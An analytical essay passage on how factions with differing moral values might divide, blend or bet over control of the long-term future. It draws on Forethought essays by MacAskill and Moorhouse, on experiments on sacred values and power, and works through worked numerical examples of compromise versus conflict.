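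Like Harsanyi's utilities, the scores describe preferences between gambles, so a future scores below 0.5 if it is worse than a 50-50 gamble between the best future and extinction.

### Which views are fussy

Linear views are fussy about both how many resources people use and how they use them. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on a linear view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. To come close to what was possible, people would also have to use nearly all of those galaxies in the right way. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses of matter to produce far more value per unit than almost any other use, just as a few cities are far larger than most and a few scientific papers are cited far more than most.

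They also cite a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about the distant future, because respondents rated intensity from memory, and a twofold gap would still leave the second-best experience worth a lot. A better reason for their conclusion is the enormous number of possible minds and experiences, most of which nobody has tried.

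Many bounded views, which limit how good the future can be, behave like linear ones, even though they seem easier to satisfy. Suppose the limit applies to the whole universe, including any distant civilisations. Suppose also that the rest of the universe contains a million units of good, our civilisation can add 100, and value is the square root of the total. Adding all 100 units raises value from 1,000 to about 1,000.05, and adding 50 raises it by almost exactly half as much. A faction with this view would gain almost nothing from the insurance that makes compromise attractive when value is concave in a faction's own resources.

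If the limit instead applies only to the difference our own civilisation makes, a fairly small civilisation could come close to it. But if the view counts good and bad separately, it becomes extremely fussy about bad things, because one star system's worth of suffering in a civilisation that fills the reachable universe could keep the future from being mostly great.

A bounded view is easygoing if it subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find such a view implausible. Under it, a future might count as mostly great if it contained a million galaxies of bad lives, a million galaxies of good lives that exactly offset them, and one small utopia around a single star. Without the utopia, the same future would be no better than extinction.

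They conclude that the correct view is probably fussy. But their argument is about which views are plausible, and a bargain depends on what the factions want. Many factions may have modest aims that a philosopher would find hard to defend, and that modesty makes it easier to reach a deal with them.

### The case for a broader target

The fussy conclusion is hard to believe when applied to particular choices. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that it means preferring a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction to a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. Most people would presumably prefer the guarantee. By the definition of the scores, those people value the guaranteed future at more than 0.6, so they are easygoing about it.

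Forethought's *Better Futures* replies that someone could believe the gamble is better and still think it wrong to take such a risk with other people's lives. This may explain some of the reluctance, but people might also refuse the gamble because they think a guaranteed common-sense utopia is nearly as good as a future can be.

Under moral uncertainty, whether common-sense utopia counts as mostly great depends on how moral views are compared. In one example, a person gives equal credence to three views, a linear one that scores the utopia at 0.0001 and two bounded ones that score it at 0.8. The average is about 0.53, so the utopia counts as mostly great. This average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views. On that assumption, anyone who learned in the 1920s that the reachable universe was a billion times larger than they had thought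 would have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its previous weight. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore prefer scales on which the linear view counts for more.

Katja Grace, who researches AI risk, questioned Yudkowsky's claim in a 2019 essay. She pointed out that software had learned to generate convincing human faces, although faces are also complicated and easy to get wrong. She also argued that the danger depends on whether people can correct mistakes faster than AI gains influence. Yudkowsky's examples involve a single mind that optimises the whole future and nobody can correct. Several factions that can object to each other's plans are in a better position, at least until they agree to a permanent division.

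A future with a low score also may not be miserable. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that a future with only a hundred-thousandth of the best achievable value can sound barren, though even our own world without its pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. A faction can accept this and still prefer to gamble on victory over taking a share, because the choice depends on how much better victory would be.

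### Dividing territory between fussy factions

Suppose two factions have linear, fussy values, and each considers the other's ideal future worthless. If they divide the territory equally and each runs its own half exactly as it wishes, each gets 50 points out of 100, the same as it would expect from a contest at even odds that did no damage. Neither faction loses anything by being fussy under this kind of compromise, because neither has to dilute its ideal. But usually each side gains only by avoiding the damage of a fight.

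Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob seem to have more in common with each other than with Claudia, but each could probably make a better bargain with her, because Annie and Bob want to use the same things in incompatible ways.

For such factions, how good a division is by the correct standard depends on how much the people who hold that standard control at the start. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that if 1% of people have altruistic preferences when the bargaining takes place, they will make up about 10% of those with roughly linear preferences. If they all held the correct values and every linear faction got a share in proportion to its membership, a division would achieve about 10% of the possible value.

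### Blending ideals in one place

Instead of dividing the territory, the factions could build one society that combines their ideals, but this can be much worse. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so a future that fails on one factor loses most of its value even if it does well on the others. They compare this to a person whose life is going well in every way except for severe chronic pain.

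Suppose two factions each judge a society by scoring five features and multiplying the scores. They want opposite things on every feature and settle halfway on each. Each faction then scores the society at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/32, or about 3 points out of 100, compared with 50 from a division. Both factions would be far better off living apart, even though the compromise might look fair.

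The result is very different if the factions care about different features. Two views are resource-compatible if the same resources can nearly satisfy both. In Forethought's example, one group cares only about bliss and another cares mainly about wisdom. They could create beings who are both very blissful and very wise, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call a hybrid good.

Suppose a mind with both qualities takes 25% more resources to run than a mind with only one, and is just as valuable to each group. If all the resources go to such minds, each group gets 80 points, since 1/1.25 = 0.8. Dividing the resources evenly between the groups gives each 50 points, which would be better only if minds with both qualities took more than twice the resources to run.

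A hybrid can also make a deal possible when one side is much stronger. If the bliss faction has a 90% chance of winning a contest that uses up no resources, it expects 90 points from the contest and will reject a future made up entirely of hybrid minds, which is worth 80 to it. But if half the resources go to hybrid minds and half to minds that are only blissful, the bliss faction gets 90 points, as much as it expects from the contest, and the wisdom faction gets 40 instead of an expected 10.

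MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that linear views will often be compatible in this way, because each view's most efficient use of resources is likely to be very specific. A mind designed for both wisdom and bliss might be capable of only 5% as much bliss as one designed for bliss alone. The bliss faction would then do better with half the territory than with such hybrid minds everywhere. Hybrids therefore seem most promising for factions that care about a few broad qualities and don't need the most extreme version of any.

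### The argument for a single decision-maker

In the notes to *How to Make the Future Better*, his essay for Forethought, MacAskill uses the multiplication of factors to make an argument for concentrating power. Suppose the value of the future is the product of five factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average of each factor is 1/2. If the factors are independent, the average of their product is:

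(1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 0.03

If all five factors always have the same value u, the product is u⁵, and its average over all values of u from 0 to 1 is:

∫ u⁵ du = 1/6, or about 0.17

The average product is more than five times as high when the factors move together as when they are independent, although no single factor is better on average. The difference comes from the rare cases in which everything goes well. The chance that the product is above 0.5 is about 13% if the factors move together and less than 0.1% if they are independent.

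MacAskill suggests that one decision-maker might produce this kind of correlation, because someone wise enough to get one issue right may get the others right too. A single decision-maker could even be better overall despite doing somewhat worse on each issue. With five factors, one who averaged about 0.36 on each would match five independent decision-makers who averaged 0.5.

He calls the argument intriguing but says it should be "handled with care" because centralised power has a terrible record. He thinks people should at least investigate it more thoroughly before acting on it. The argument conflicts with the rest of his essay, which mostly favours distributing power.

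The arithmetic supports having one faction control all five issues within a region, but not necessarily everywhere. Suppose ten factions each govern a tenth of the territory, and each handles all five issues about equally well or badly in its own region. Each region then has an average value of 1/6, and so does the whole future if value is linear across regions. Dividing the territory is as good on average as having a single ruler, and it makes a nearly worthless future much less likely. The average falls to 1/32 when different factions control different issues everywhere, for example if one decides how society treats digital minds and another decides how many people there should be.

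The factions have to settle some issues jointly, such as whether regions may attack one another. If one of the five factors is common to every region and independent of the others, the average is 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10, still about three times 1/32. The argument is therefore a reason to let each faction run its own region coherently and to keep shared decisions few.

Even the correlation is doubtful. A ruler may be excellent on one issue and disastrous on another, and several factions that share good advisers may succeed or fail together. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical review of the essays, also objects that factors between 0 and 1 exclude futures that are worse than nothing, such as one in which people spread suffering wildlife across the universe. If each of the five factors ran from −1 to 1, the average product would be zero whether or not they moved together, and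 the advantage of a single ruler would disappear. But two failures multiplied together would then count as a success, which would make the model absurd.

According to the review, hundreds of factors would make the expected value of an ordinary future astronomically small. With 100 independent factors, it is about one part in 10³⁰, while with perfect correlation it is 1/101. A model that makes dictatorship look that much better just because someone lists more issues is not a safe guide to how people should govern.

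### When half is worth much less than half

If value is the square of resources, as it was for Tomasik's agent who wanted one enormous happy brain, half the resources gives only a quarter of the value. A faction with such values would rather fight at even odds than divide the resources equally, even if fighting destroyed a fifth of the value.

More generally, let value be the share of resources raised to the power k, and let d be the fraction of value that conflict destroys. At even odds, an equal division is better than fighting if:

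0.5ᵏ > 0.5 × (1 − d)

With d at 0.2, this holds only while k is below about 1.32. The limit rises as conflict becomes more destructive:

| Fraction of value lost to conflict | An equal division is better if k is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 1.15 |
| 20% | 1.32 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 75% | 3 |

If conflict destroys a fifth of the resources instead of a fifth of the value, the limit at 20% is about 1.47, because a faction whose value is convex in resources loses more than a fifth of the value when it loses a fifth of the resources.

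A deal can still be possible if the rival has concave value. Suppose one faction's value is the square of its share and the other's is the square root. At even odds, a contest that wastes no resources is worth 0.5 to each. If the first takes 73% and the second 27%, their shares are worth about 0.53 and 0.52, so both prefer the deal. When both sides have convex value, the fair lottery considered earlier is the better alternative to fighting, provided the loser cannot start a war afterwards.

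Forethought's notes call convex views "ultra-fanatical" because people who hold them would accept a high probability of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly faster. This is true only of very steep convex views. If settling faster brings 1% more resources, a faction whose value grows with the square of its resources would accept about a 2% risk of extinction to get them, compared with 1% for a faction with linear value. A faction whose value grows with the 100th power of its resources would accept a risk of about 63%.

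Tomasik thought agents with convex value were rare. That may be true of people who want more happy lives or more paperclips, but Forethought observes that on many historical moral views, it was crucial that one's own religion, nation or empire dominate. Some people may also want to own more of the cosmos than their rivals do. If a faction cares only about having more than half, an equal division is worth nothing to it, and no division can satisfy two such factions at once.

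### Deals that permit an atrocity

Some factions might refuse a deal however much they were offered. Suppose a faction believes that an atrocity anywhere spoils the whole future. A deal that gives it 99% of all territory but lets its rival torture conscious minds in the remaining 1% is worth nothing to it. A contest at even odds that destroys a fifth of the value is still worth 40 points to it, so it would rather fight. Letting each side run its own region as it likes suits fussy factions with linear values, but it is unacceptable to this faction.

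The philosopher Avishai Margalit defended a similar refusal in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010). He calls a compromise rotten if it establishes or maintains an inhuman regime, meaning one of systematic cruelty and humiliation. Margalit thinks people should often accept less justice for the sake of peace, but should never agree to a rotten compromise, whatever they would gain from it. The cases he discusses include the acceptance of slavery in the United States Constitution and the 1945 Yalta agreement to return Soviet citizens to Stalin, many of them against their will.

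Margalit's rule forbids people to sign certain agreements, but it does not require them to fight for control. A state could refuse to endorse slavery in a neighbouring country without trying to conquer it. Americans who opposed slavery in 1787 could have rejected the Constitution and accepted two separate countries, though it is far from clear that this would have freed anyone sooner. Someone who cares only about results might sign a deal that Margalit would reject, if refusing it would leave more people enslaved.

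The belief that one atrocity makes a whole future worthless is also hard to act on. A war for control would almost certainly involve atrocities. If those count, fighting and compromise both lead to worthless futures, and the belief gives no reason to prefer either. It favours a bid for control only if an atrocity that lasts forever is much worse than one that ends with the war.

Banning atrocities in every region would often make a deal possible. Each faction could govern its own region as it liked within that limit, and the faction that had refused 99% of the territory might now accept half. The rival would lose little if it had no particular wish for cruelty. But the two sides have to agree on what an atrocity is. The welfarists might include predation in the wild, and banning that would end much of what the ecologists want to preserve.

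### Experiments on sacred values

Psychologists and anthropologists have tested how people respond to deals over sacred values. In experiments published in *PNAS* in 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues questioned 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Each participant considered one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal:

- Their own side gave up something that many of them considered sacred, such as land or the refugees' right to return.
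- Their side made the same concession but also received a material benefit, such as money.
- Their side made the same concession, and the other side gave up something that it considered sacred.

Adding a material benefit to the deal made people who regarded the issue as sacred react with more anger or disgust and increased their support for violent opposition to the deal. A sacred concession from the other side had the opposite effect on them. People who did not regard the issue as sacred found the deal more acceptable when it included the material benefit.

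Atran, Robert Axelrod and Richard Davis reported similar reactions among political leaders in *Science* the same year. A senior Hamas official rejected the idea of giving up the right of return for a large amount of American aid. He was more receptive to an Israeli apology for the events of 1948, though he said it would be only a beginning. In a survey published in 2010, Morteza Dehghani and colleagues found that a small but politically significant group of Iranians treated their country's nuclear energy programme as sacred. Offers of economic benefits and threats of economic penalties both made this group angrier and less willing to accept a deal to end the programme.

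Most of these results come from asking people about imaginary deals, and people might respond differently to a real one. Some of the symbolic concessions would also have practical consequences. For example, if Palestinians gave up the right of return, settlers might feel safer as well as respected, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the symbolism.

The results are still a problem for models in which a larger offer never makes a deal worse. A faction with convex value will accept half if its rival adds enough resources, but someone with a sacred value may take the extra resources as an insult. If the welfarists see agreeing to tolerate any suffering as a betrayal, the ecologists might have a better chance of reaching a deal by giving up some of the predators they prize than by offering more land.

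## Near-certainty of being right or of winning

Some factions are almost certain that their values are correct, and some are almost certain that they would win. These two kinds of confidence affect the choice between compromising and trying to win very differently, though either can make compromise seem pointless.

### Being nearly sure of one's values

Suppose faction A has a 70% chance of winning and values resources linearly, and its rival B offers an equal split. A has credence c in its own values and gives the remaining 1 − c to B's. By the general formula for bids and shares, A's two options are worth:

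fighting = (1 − d) × [0.7c + 0.3(1 − c)] = (1 − d) × (0.3 + 0.4c)

equal split = 0.5c + 0.5(1 − c) = 0.5

If c is 0.5, fighting is worth 0.5 × (1 − d), so any damage makes the split better. If c is 0.9, fighting is worth 0.66 × (1 − d), and A should fight unless fighting would destroy more than about 24% of the value. Complete certainty raises that limit only to about 29%.

B could also offer more than half. The table shows how destructive a conflict has to be before A should accept each offer:

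| A's credence in its own values | Offer of 50% | Offer of 60% | Offer of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Any damage | Any damage | Any damage |
| 0.7 | 14% | 7% | Any damage |
| 0.9 | 24% | 12% | Any damage |
| 1.0 | 29% | 14% | Any damage |

In the last column, the offer matches A's odds of winning, so A should accept it to avoid even a minor conflict, however sure it is of its values. If A is morally certain, it counts every unit that goes to B as wasted, but this favours fighting only when the offer is lower than A's odds.

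A's general uncertainty about ethics doesn't help B much. Suppose A has a credence of only 0.1 in its own values, none in B's, and 0.9 that both are wrong. Fighting is then worth 0.07 × (1 − d) and the split is worth 0.05, so the limit is again about 29%. A becomes more willing to accept a low offer only if it thinks B in particular might be right.

### Being nearly sure of winning

Two factions can both be completely certain of their values and still make a deal. If fighting would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, each demands a share of at least 0.8 times its chance of winning. If they agree about the odds, those minimum demands add up to 0.8 of the whole, which leaves room for a deal. But if both are certain that they would win, each demands at least 0.8 of the whole, and this mutual optimism, which Fearon described, rules out a bargain.

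A deal is still possible when one side is almost certain to win and both know it, but it gives the other side little more than surrender would. Suppose A has a 99% chance of winning and is certain of its values, and a fight would destroy a fifth of the value. A expects 79.2% of the value from fighting, and B expects 0.8%. B should therefore accept anything above 0.8% of the resources, so A can demand 99% and expect B to agree.

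A fifth is probably too high an estimate of the damage in such a lopsided contest, since a side with almost no chance may give up quickly. If A could win without any damage, it would have no reason to accept less than 99%. Risk aversion wouldn't help B much either. In Moorhouse's logarithmic model, the surplus from a deal is only 0.9% of all resources when one side has a 99.9% chance of winning.

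### Overestimating the odds

A faction that is certain of its values can still be wrong to fight if it overestimates its strength by more than a little. If fighting destroys a fifth of the value, the faction should refuse an equal split only when its chance of winning is above 62.5%. If it estimates its chance at 70% and the true figure is 50%, it expects 0.56 of the original value from fighting but will get 0.40 on average, less than the 0.50 it turned down. A more generous offer lets the faction overestimate its strength by more without wrongly choosing to fight. If its rival offers 70%, it should fight only if its true chance is above 87.5%.

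Factions that start fights are also especially likely to have misjudged their chances. Suppose a faction's true chance of winning is 50%, and its estimate is equally likely to be 20 points too high or 20 points too low. It fights when it estimates 70% and accepts an equal split when it estimates 30%. So it has overestimated its chances in every fight it starts, even though its estimates are right on average.

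Experiments suggest that people usually overestimate their chances of winning. Dominic Johnson and colleagues reported in 2006 that volunteers playing a war game expected to do better than they did, and that the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. Governments may judge their chances better than these volunteers did, because they have armies and intelligence services to advise them and past wars to learn from. But there are no past cases to learn from in a fight for permanent control of the future, because nobody has ever fought one.

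### Three reasons for self-distrust

A faction that wins still has to use its power as it intended. MacAskill, in notes to his Forethought essay *How to Make the Future Better*, gives three reasons why people who seek power for good ends should doubt that they would use it for those ends.

You might keep your ideals but, through weakness of will, give in to the temptation to use power for yourself. You might also become biased if you surround yourself with people who won't tell you when you are wrong.

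Your preferences might also change. Someone who wanted power in order to end poverty might come to care less about it, or adopt a different ideology. They would not feel weak or corrupt, because they would be doing what they now wanted.

The third reason is self-deception about your current motives. MacAskill suggests that evolution may have favoured people who sincerely believed they would use power to improve the world but then used it to benefit themselves. Sincerity helps a person gain followers, so feeling sincere is not good evidence of how you would behave with power. MacAskill adds that people may be equally wrong about which other leaders would act responsibly.

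These doubts don't automatically favour a compromise, because a faction could also misuse a share. Suppose a faction is certain of its present values, has a 90% chance of winning, and would lose a tenth of the value in a fight. Fighting is worth 0.81 to it, and an equal split is worth 0.50. If it is equally likely to betray its values in both cases, the doubt reduces both figures by the same proportion and fighting remains better. The split becomes better only if the faction's chance of staying true to its values with everything is less than about 62% of its chance with half.

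It could reasonably see a difference that large, because a faction that shares power has rivals who can criticise it and whose cooperation it may need. A sole ruler would face more temptation and less resistance.

### Evidence on how people use power

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues tested the effect of power directly in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*. They made some volunteers leaders, who decided how much money they and their followers would receive. Leaders could pay themselves more by choosing options that reduced the group's total. In a study of 478 people, leaders were more likely to do this if they had more followers or more ways to divide the money.

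Several weeks before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers also asked participants what was fair. According to Government Executive (2014), the vast majority approved of a leader taking $100 and giving a follower $70, so the researchers treated taking $150 and leaving $10 as a breach of an agreed norm. They often reminded the leaders of what their peers had said. Even so, only about half of the leaders with relatively little power and 19% of those with more power kept to the norm. The greediest leaders tended to have high testosterone before the experiment.

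This is close to a small test of whether people honour a standard they accepted before knowing their own position. The result is less encouraging than that of Weidinger and colleagues, whose participants often kept to a principle they had chosen behind a veil. If the rates of 50% and 19% applied to a faction with half the resources and a faction with all of them, the split in the example above would be worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and fighting would be worth 0.81 × 0.19, or about 0.15. The calculation shows how much self-distrust could matter, but we cannot infer the real rates for governments or movements from a payment game.

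Other research is more mixed. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people whom researchers had temporarily made to feel powerful. On average, feeling powerful had no significant effect on how much people helped others, but the effect varied with how visible the behaviour was and with the type of appeal for help.

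*Differentiating the Effects of Power and Status on Unethical Behavior* (2023) combined 132 samples from 95 articles and found that people with more power behaved less ethically, while people with more status, meaning respect from others, behaved more ethically. A faction that took control by force would gain power even if no one respected it.

Power may also attract people who were already dishonest. *Cheating at the Top* reports that a dominant personality explained dishonesty more consistently than power did. It predicts that powerful people will behave worst where they put themselves forward or compete for their positions, and less badly where positions rotate. A struggle for control of the future would presumably favour dominant people. An idealistic movement should therefore worry about which of its members would end up in charge, even if power would not corrupt most of them.

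Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* adds some rough evidence about how much billionaires give away. They own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This suggests that people who can easily satisfy their own wants don't necessarily spend the rest on others. It isn't evidence that they failed to follow through on their intentions, since many of them never promised to give more.

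### How certain anyone can be about values

Anyone who denies that there are moral facts but is sure of their values is predicting where their own reflection would end. In the same essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Advanced AI could help people reflect for the equivalent of millions of years, so their convictions today may be weak evidence of where they would end up.

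Even agreeing on a whole moral theory might not be enough for two people to want the same future. Both could become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. If only a narrow range of futures captures most of the value, each might consider the other's ideal future a waste.

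If there are moral facts, agreement is more likely, but the truth might be strange. People might learn what is right and not want to do it, or avoid learning it because they suspect it would demand too much. A faction can be confident about simple claims, such as that torture is bad, and still have little reason to be 99% sure of its entire plan for the universe.

### Three ways moral reflection could turn out

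Uncertainty about where reflection leads can also seem to support a bid for control, in case nobody else comes to share your values. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer this by considering how many beings would, in good conditions, come to hold the correct values and act on them:

- **No convergence:** beings with different preferences almost never end up with the same values.
- **Human convergence:** people generally agree with each other, but AIs and aliens generally do not agree with people.
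- **Broad convergence:** a reasonably high proportion of people, AIs and aliens all agree.

Factions often believe that only their fellow citizens or believers would converge on the right values. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is less likely than it seems. Shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to the same specific values. Something about the world would also have to lead people to them, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, and it would probably lead outsiders to them too. Otherwise, members of a victorious faction would probably come to disagree with each other.

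The more likely cases are therefore no convergence and broad convergence. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people who were sure there would be no convergence would have an argument for seeking power. But in their example, someone who starts with a billionth of all power gains only about a millionth of the possible value from a lifetime of successful effort.

They suppose that, under broad convergence, civilisation has an 80% chance of surviving and a surviving civilisation would achieve 10% of the possible value. Raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000 then adds 0.00001 × 0.1, or one part in a million, to the expected value. Raising the 10% by one part in a million adds almost as much. They think a dedicated career could achieve more than either, so an ordinary person should act mainly as if broad convergence were true.

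On this argument, seeking power helps most when the future will be almost worthless by your standards whatever you do. MacAskill adds a more personal reason, which he and Moorhouse call much more debatable. He expects that, without convergence, he would care less about what happens on a cosmic scale and his values would stay closer to today's common sense.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, the critical review, objects that the argument assumes people reach moral truth by reflecting, and asks for a defence of this assumption. A faction that relies on revelation or tradition might not expect its rivals to find the truth by thinking harder, even with superintelligent advisers.

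### A faction that already has a lot of power

MacAskill and Moorhouse concede in a note to the Forethought essay that their argument fails for anyone who is already extremely powerful. Such a person or faction can gain far more than a millionth of the possible value by winning.

Faction A from the earlier example is certain of its values, has a 70% chance of winning and would lose a fifth of the value in a fight. With no convergence, fighting is worth 0.56, which is 0.06 more than an equal split. With broad convergence, B would eventually use its resources as well as A would, so A would gain nothing by winning and would still lose a fifth of the value by fighting.

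How much that fifth matters depends on how good the future would otherwise be. If broad convergence would lead to the best possible future, fighting would lose 0.2, and A should fight only if it thinks the chance of broad convergence is below about 23%. But if the future would achieve only 10% of the possible value, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose, fighting would lose 0.02, and A should fight if it thinks that chance is below 75%. If A's chance of winning were 95%, these thresholds would rise to about 57% and 93%.

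By their figures, then, a great power has much less reason for restraint than an individual does. But a great power can also do far more good by cooperating. Suppose that under broad convergence, A and B could together raise the value of the future from 0.1 to 0.3, but fighting would end that chance. Cooperation would be worth 0.3 and fighting 0.08. At 70% odds, A should then fight only if it thinks broad convergence is less than about 21% likely.

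### Betting on which values are correct

Factions that are sure of their values could also settle the dispute with a bet. Suppose A and B each control half the resources and agree that an impartial judge will one day decide whose values are correct, and that the winner will get everything.

If exactly one of them is right and the judge never makes a mistake, all the resources go to the correct values, so the bet is worth 1, compared with 0.5 for an equal split. With a 70% chance of winning and a credence of 0.9 in its own values, A expects 0.66 from fighting even if the conflict does no damage, or about 0.53 if it destroys a fifth of the value. The bet's value equals the judge's probability of being right, so with a judge who is right 70% of the time, the bet would still be better than fighting or splitting equally.

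The bet appeals to both sides because each is confident in its own values, which is also why they disagree. If each is 90% sure of its values and trusts the judge, each expects to win. Overconfidence about ethics therefore makes this bargain easier to reach, unlike overconfidence about military strength, which makes bargains harder. A faction that claims to be certain but refuses a fair bet may be less sure than it says.

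A faction that is nearly sure of both its values and its victory has less reason to agree. Suppose A has a 99% chance of winning without any damage and a credence of 0.9 in its own values. Fighting is then worth about 0.89, so A should still prefer a judge who is right 95% of the time. If A is completely certain of its values, fighting is worth 0.99 and A should refuse the judge.

These figures assume that A wants the correct values to win even if they turn out to be B's. Philosophers call this wanting the good *de dicto*, whatever it turns out to be. Ecologists who simply want ecosystems to survive would see the bet only as a chance for their own side to win. They might like the odds but would have no moral reason to be pleased if the judge ruled against them.

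### How much a bet can gain

In Moorhouse's Forethought essay on early agreements, Ava and Ben both gain from a moral bet even though they agree about the probabilities. Ava cares about a view that has a 10% chance of being correct. Each of them starts with 50 units, so the bet can at most double what she will have if that view is correct.

In a large market, she could buy from many people. At fair prices, giving up one unit in the 90% case buys nine units in the 10% case. If she gives up all 50 of her units in the likelier case, she gets 450 more in the other, for a total of 500, or ten times what she had. In general, if the view has probability q and makes each unit do m times as much good, her expected impact is multiplied by:

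m / (qm + 1 − q)

However large m is, this can't exceed 1/q:

| Probability that the view is correct | Gain if m is 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 times | 100 times |
| 10% | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.11 times | 1.11 times |

Bets are therefore most useful to people who care about a possibility that is unlikely but morally important. If everyone thinks a view is 90% likely, its supporters can gain only about 11% by betting on it. They can gain more if other people are sceptical, because sceptics will offer better odds.

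A successful bet also benefits everyone else who shares the winner's values, so each supporter has a reason to let others take the risk. Moorhouse suggests that supporters could agree to each stake a little, but large groups are hard to organise, and any member can hold out for better terms.

### Finding a judge

Choosing an AI model as the judge, as Moorhouse suggests, would itself be a negotiation, because each side would favour models and questions that suited its own view. An AI would have some advantages over a human judge. It would have no personal ties to either side, its biases might be easier to inspect, and it could build up a record of answering similar questions fairly. The parties could also agree to cancel the bet if the AI reached no firm conclusion.

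Whether any judge could be impartial depends partly on how much convergence there is. Under broad convergence, different well-designed judges should tend to reach the same answer, and the losing side might come to accept it. With no convergence, the verdict would depend on the judge's starting assumptions, so choosing the judge would amount to choosing the winner. Bets would therefore work worst when there is no convergence, which is also when a powerful faction has most to gain from fighting.

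Narrower questions are easier to judge. Moorhouse mentions bets about which theory of consciousness is correct, or whether the same resources could relieve more wild-animal suffering than people expect. The welfarists and ecologists might bet on whether insects feel pain. If insects do, the welfarists would have far more suffering to prevent and could use extra resources. If not, the ecologists could receive more land. The losing side would have to accept a finding about insects, but not that its values were wrong.
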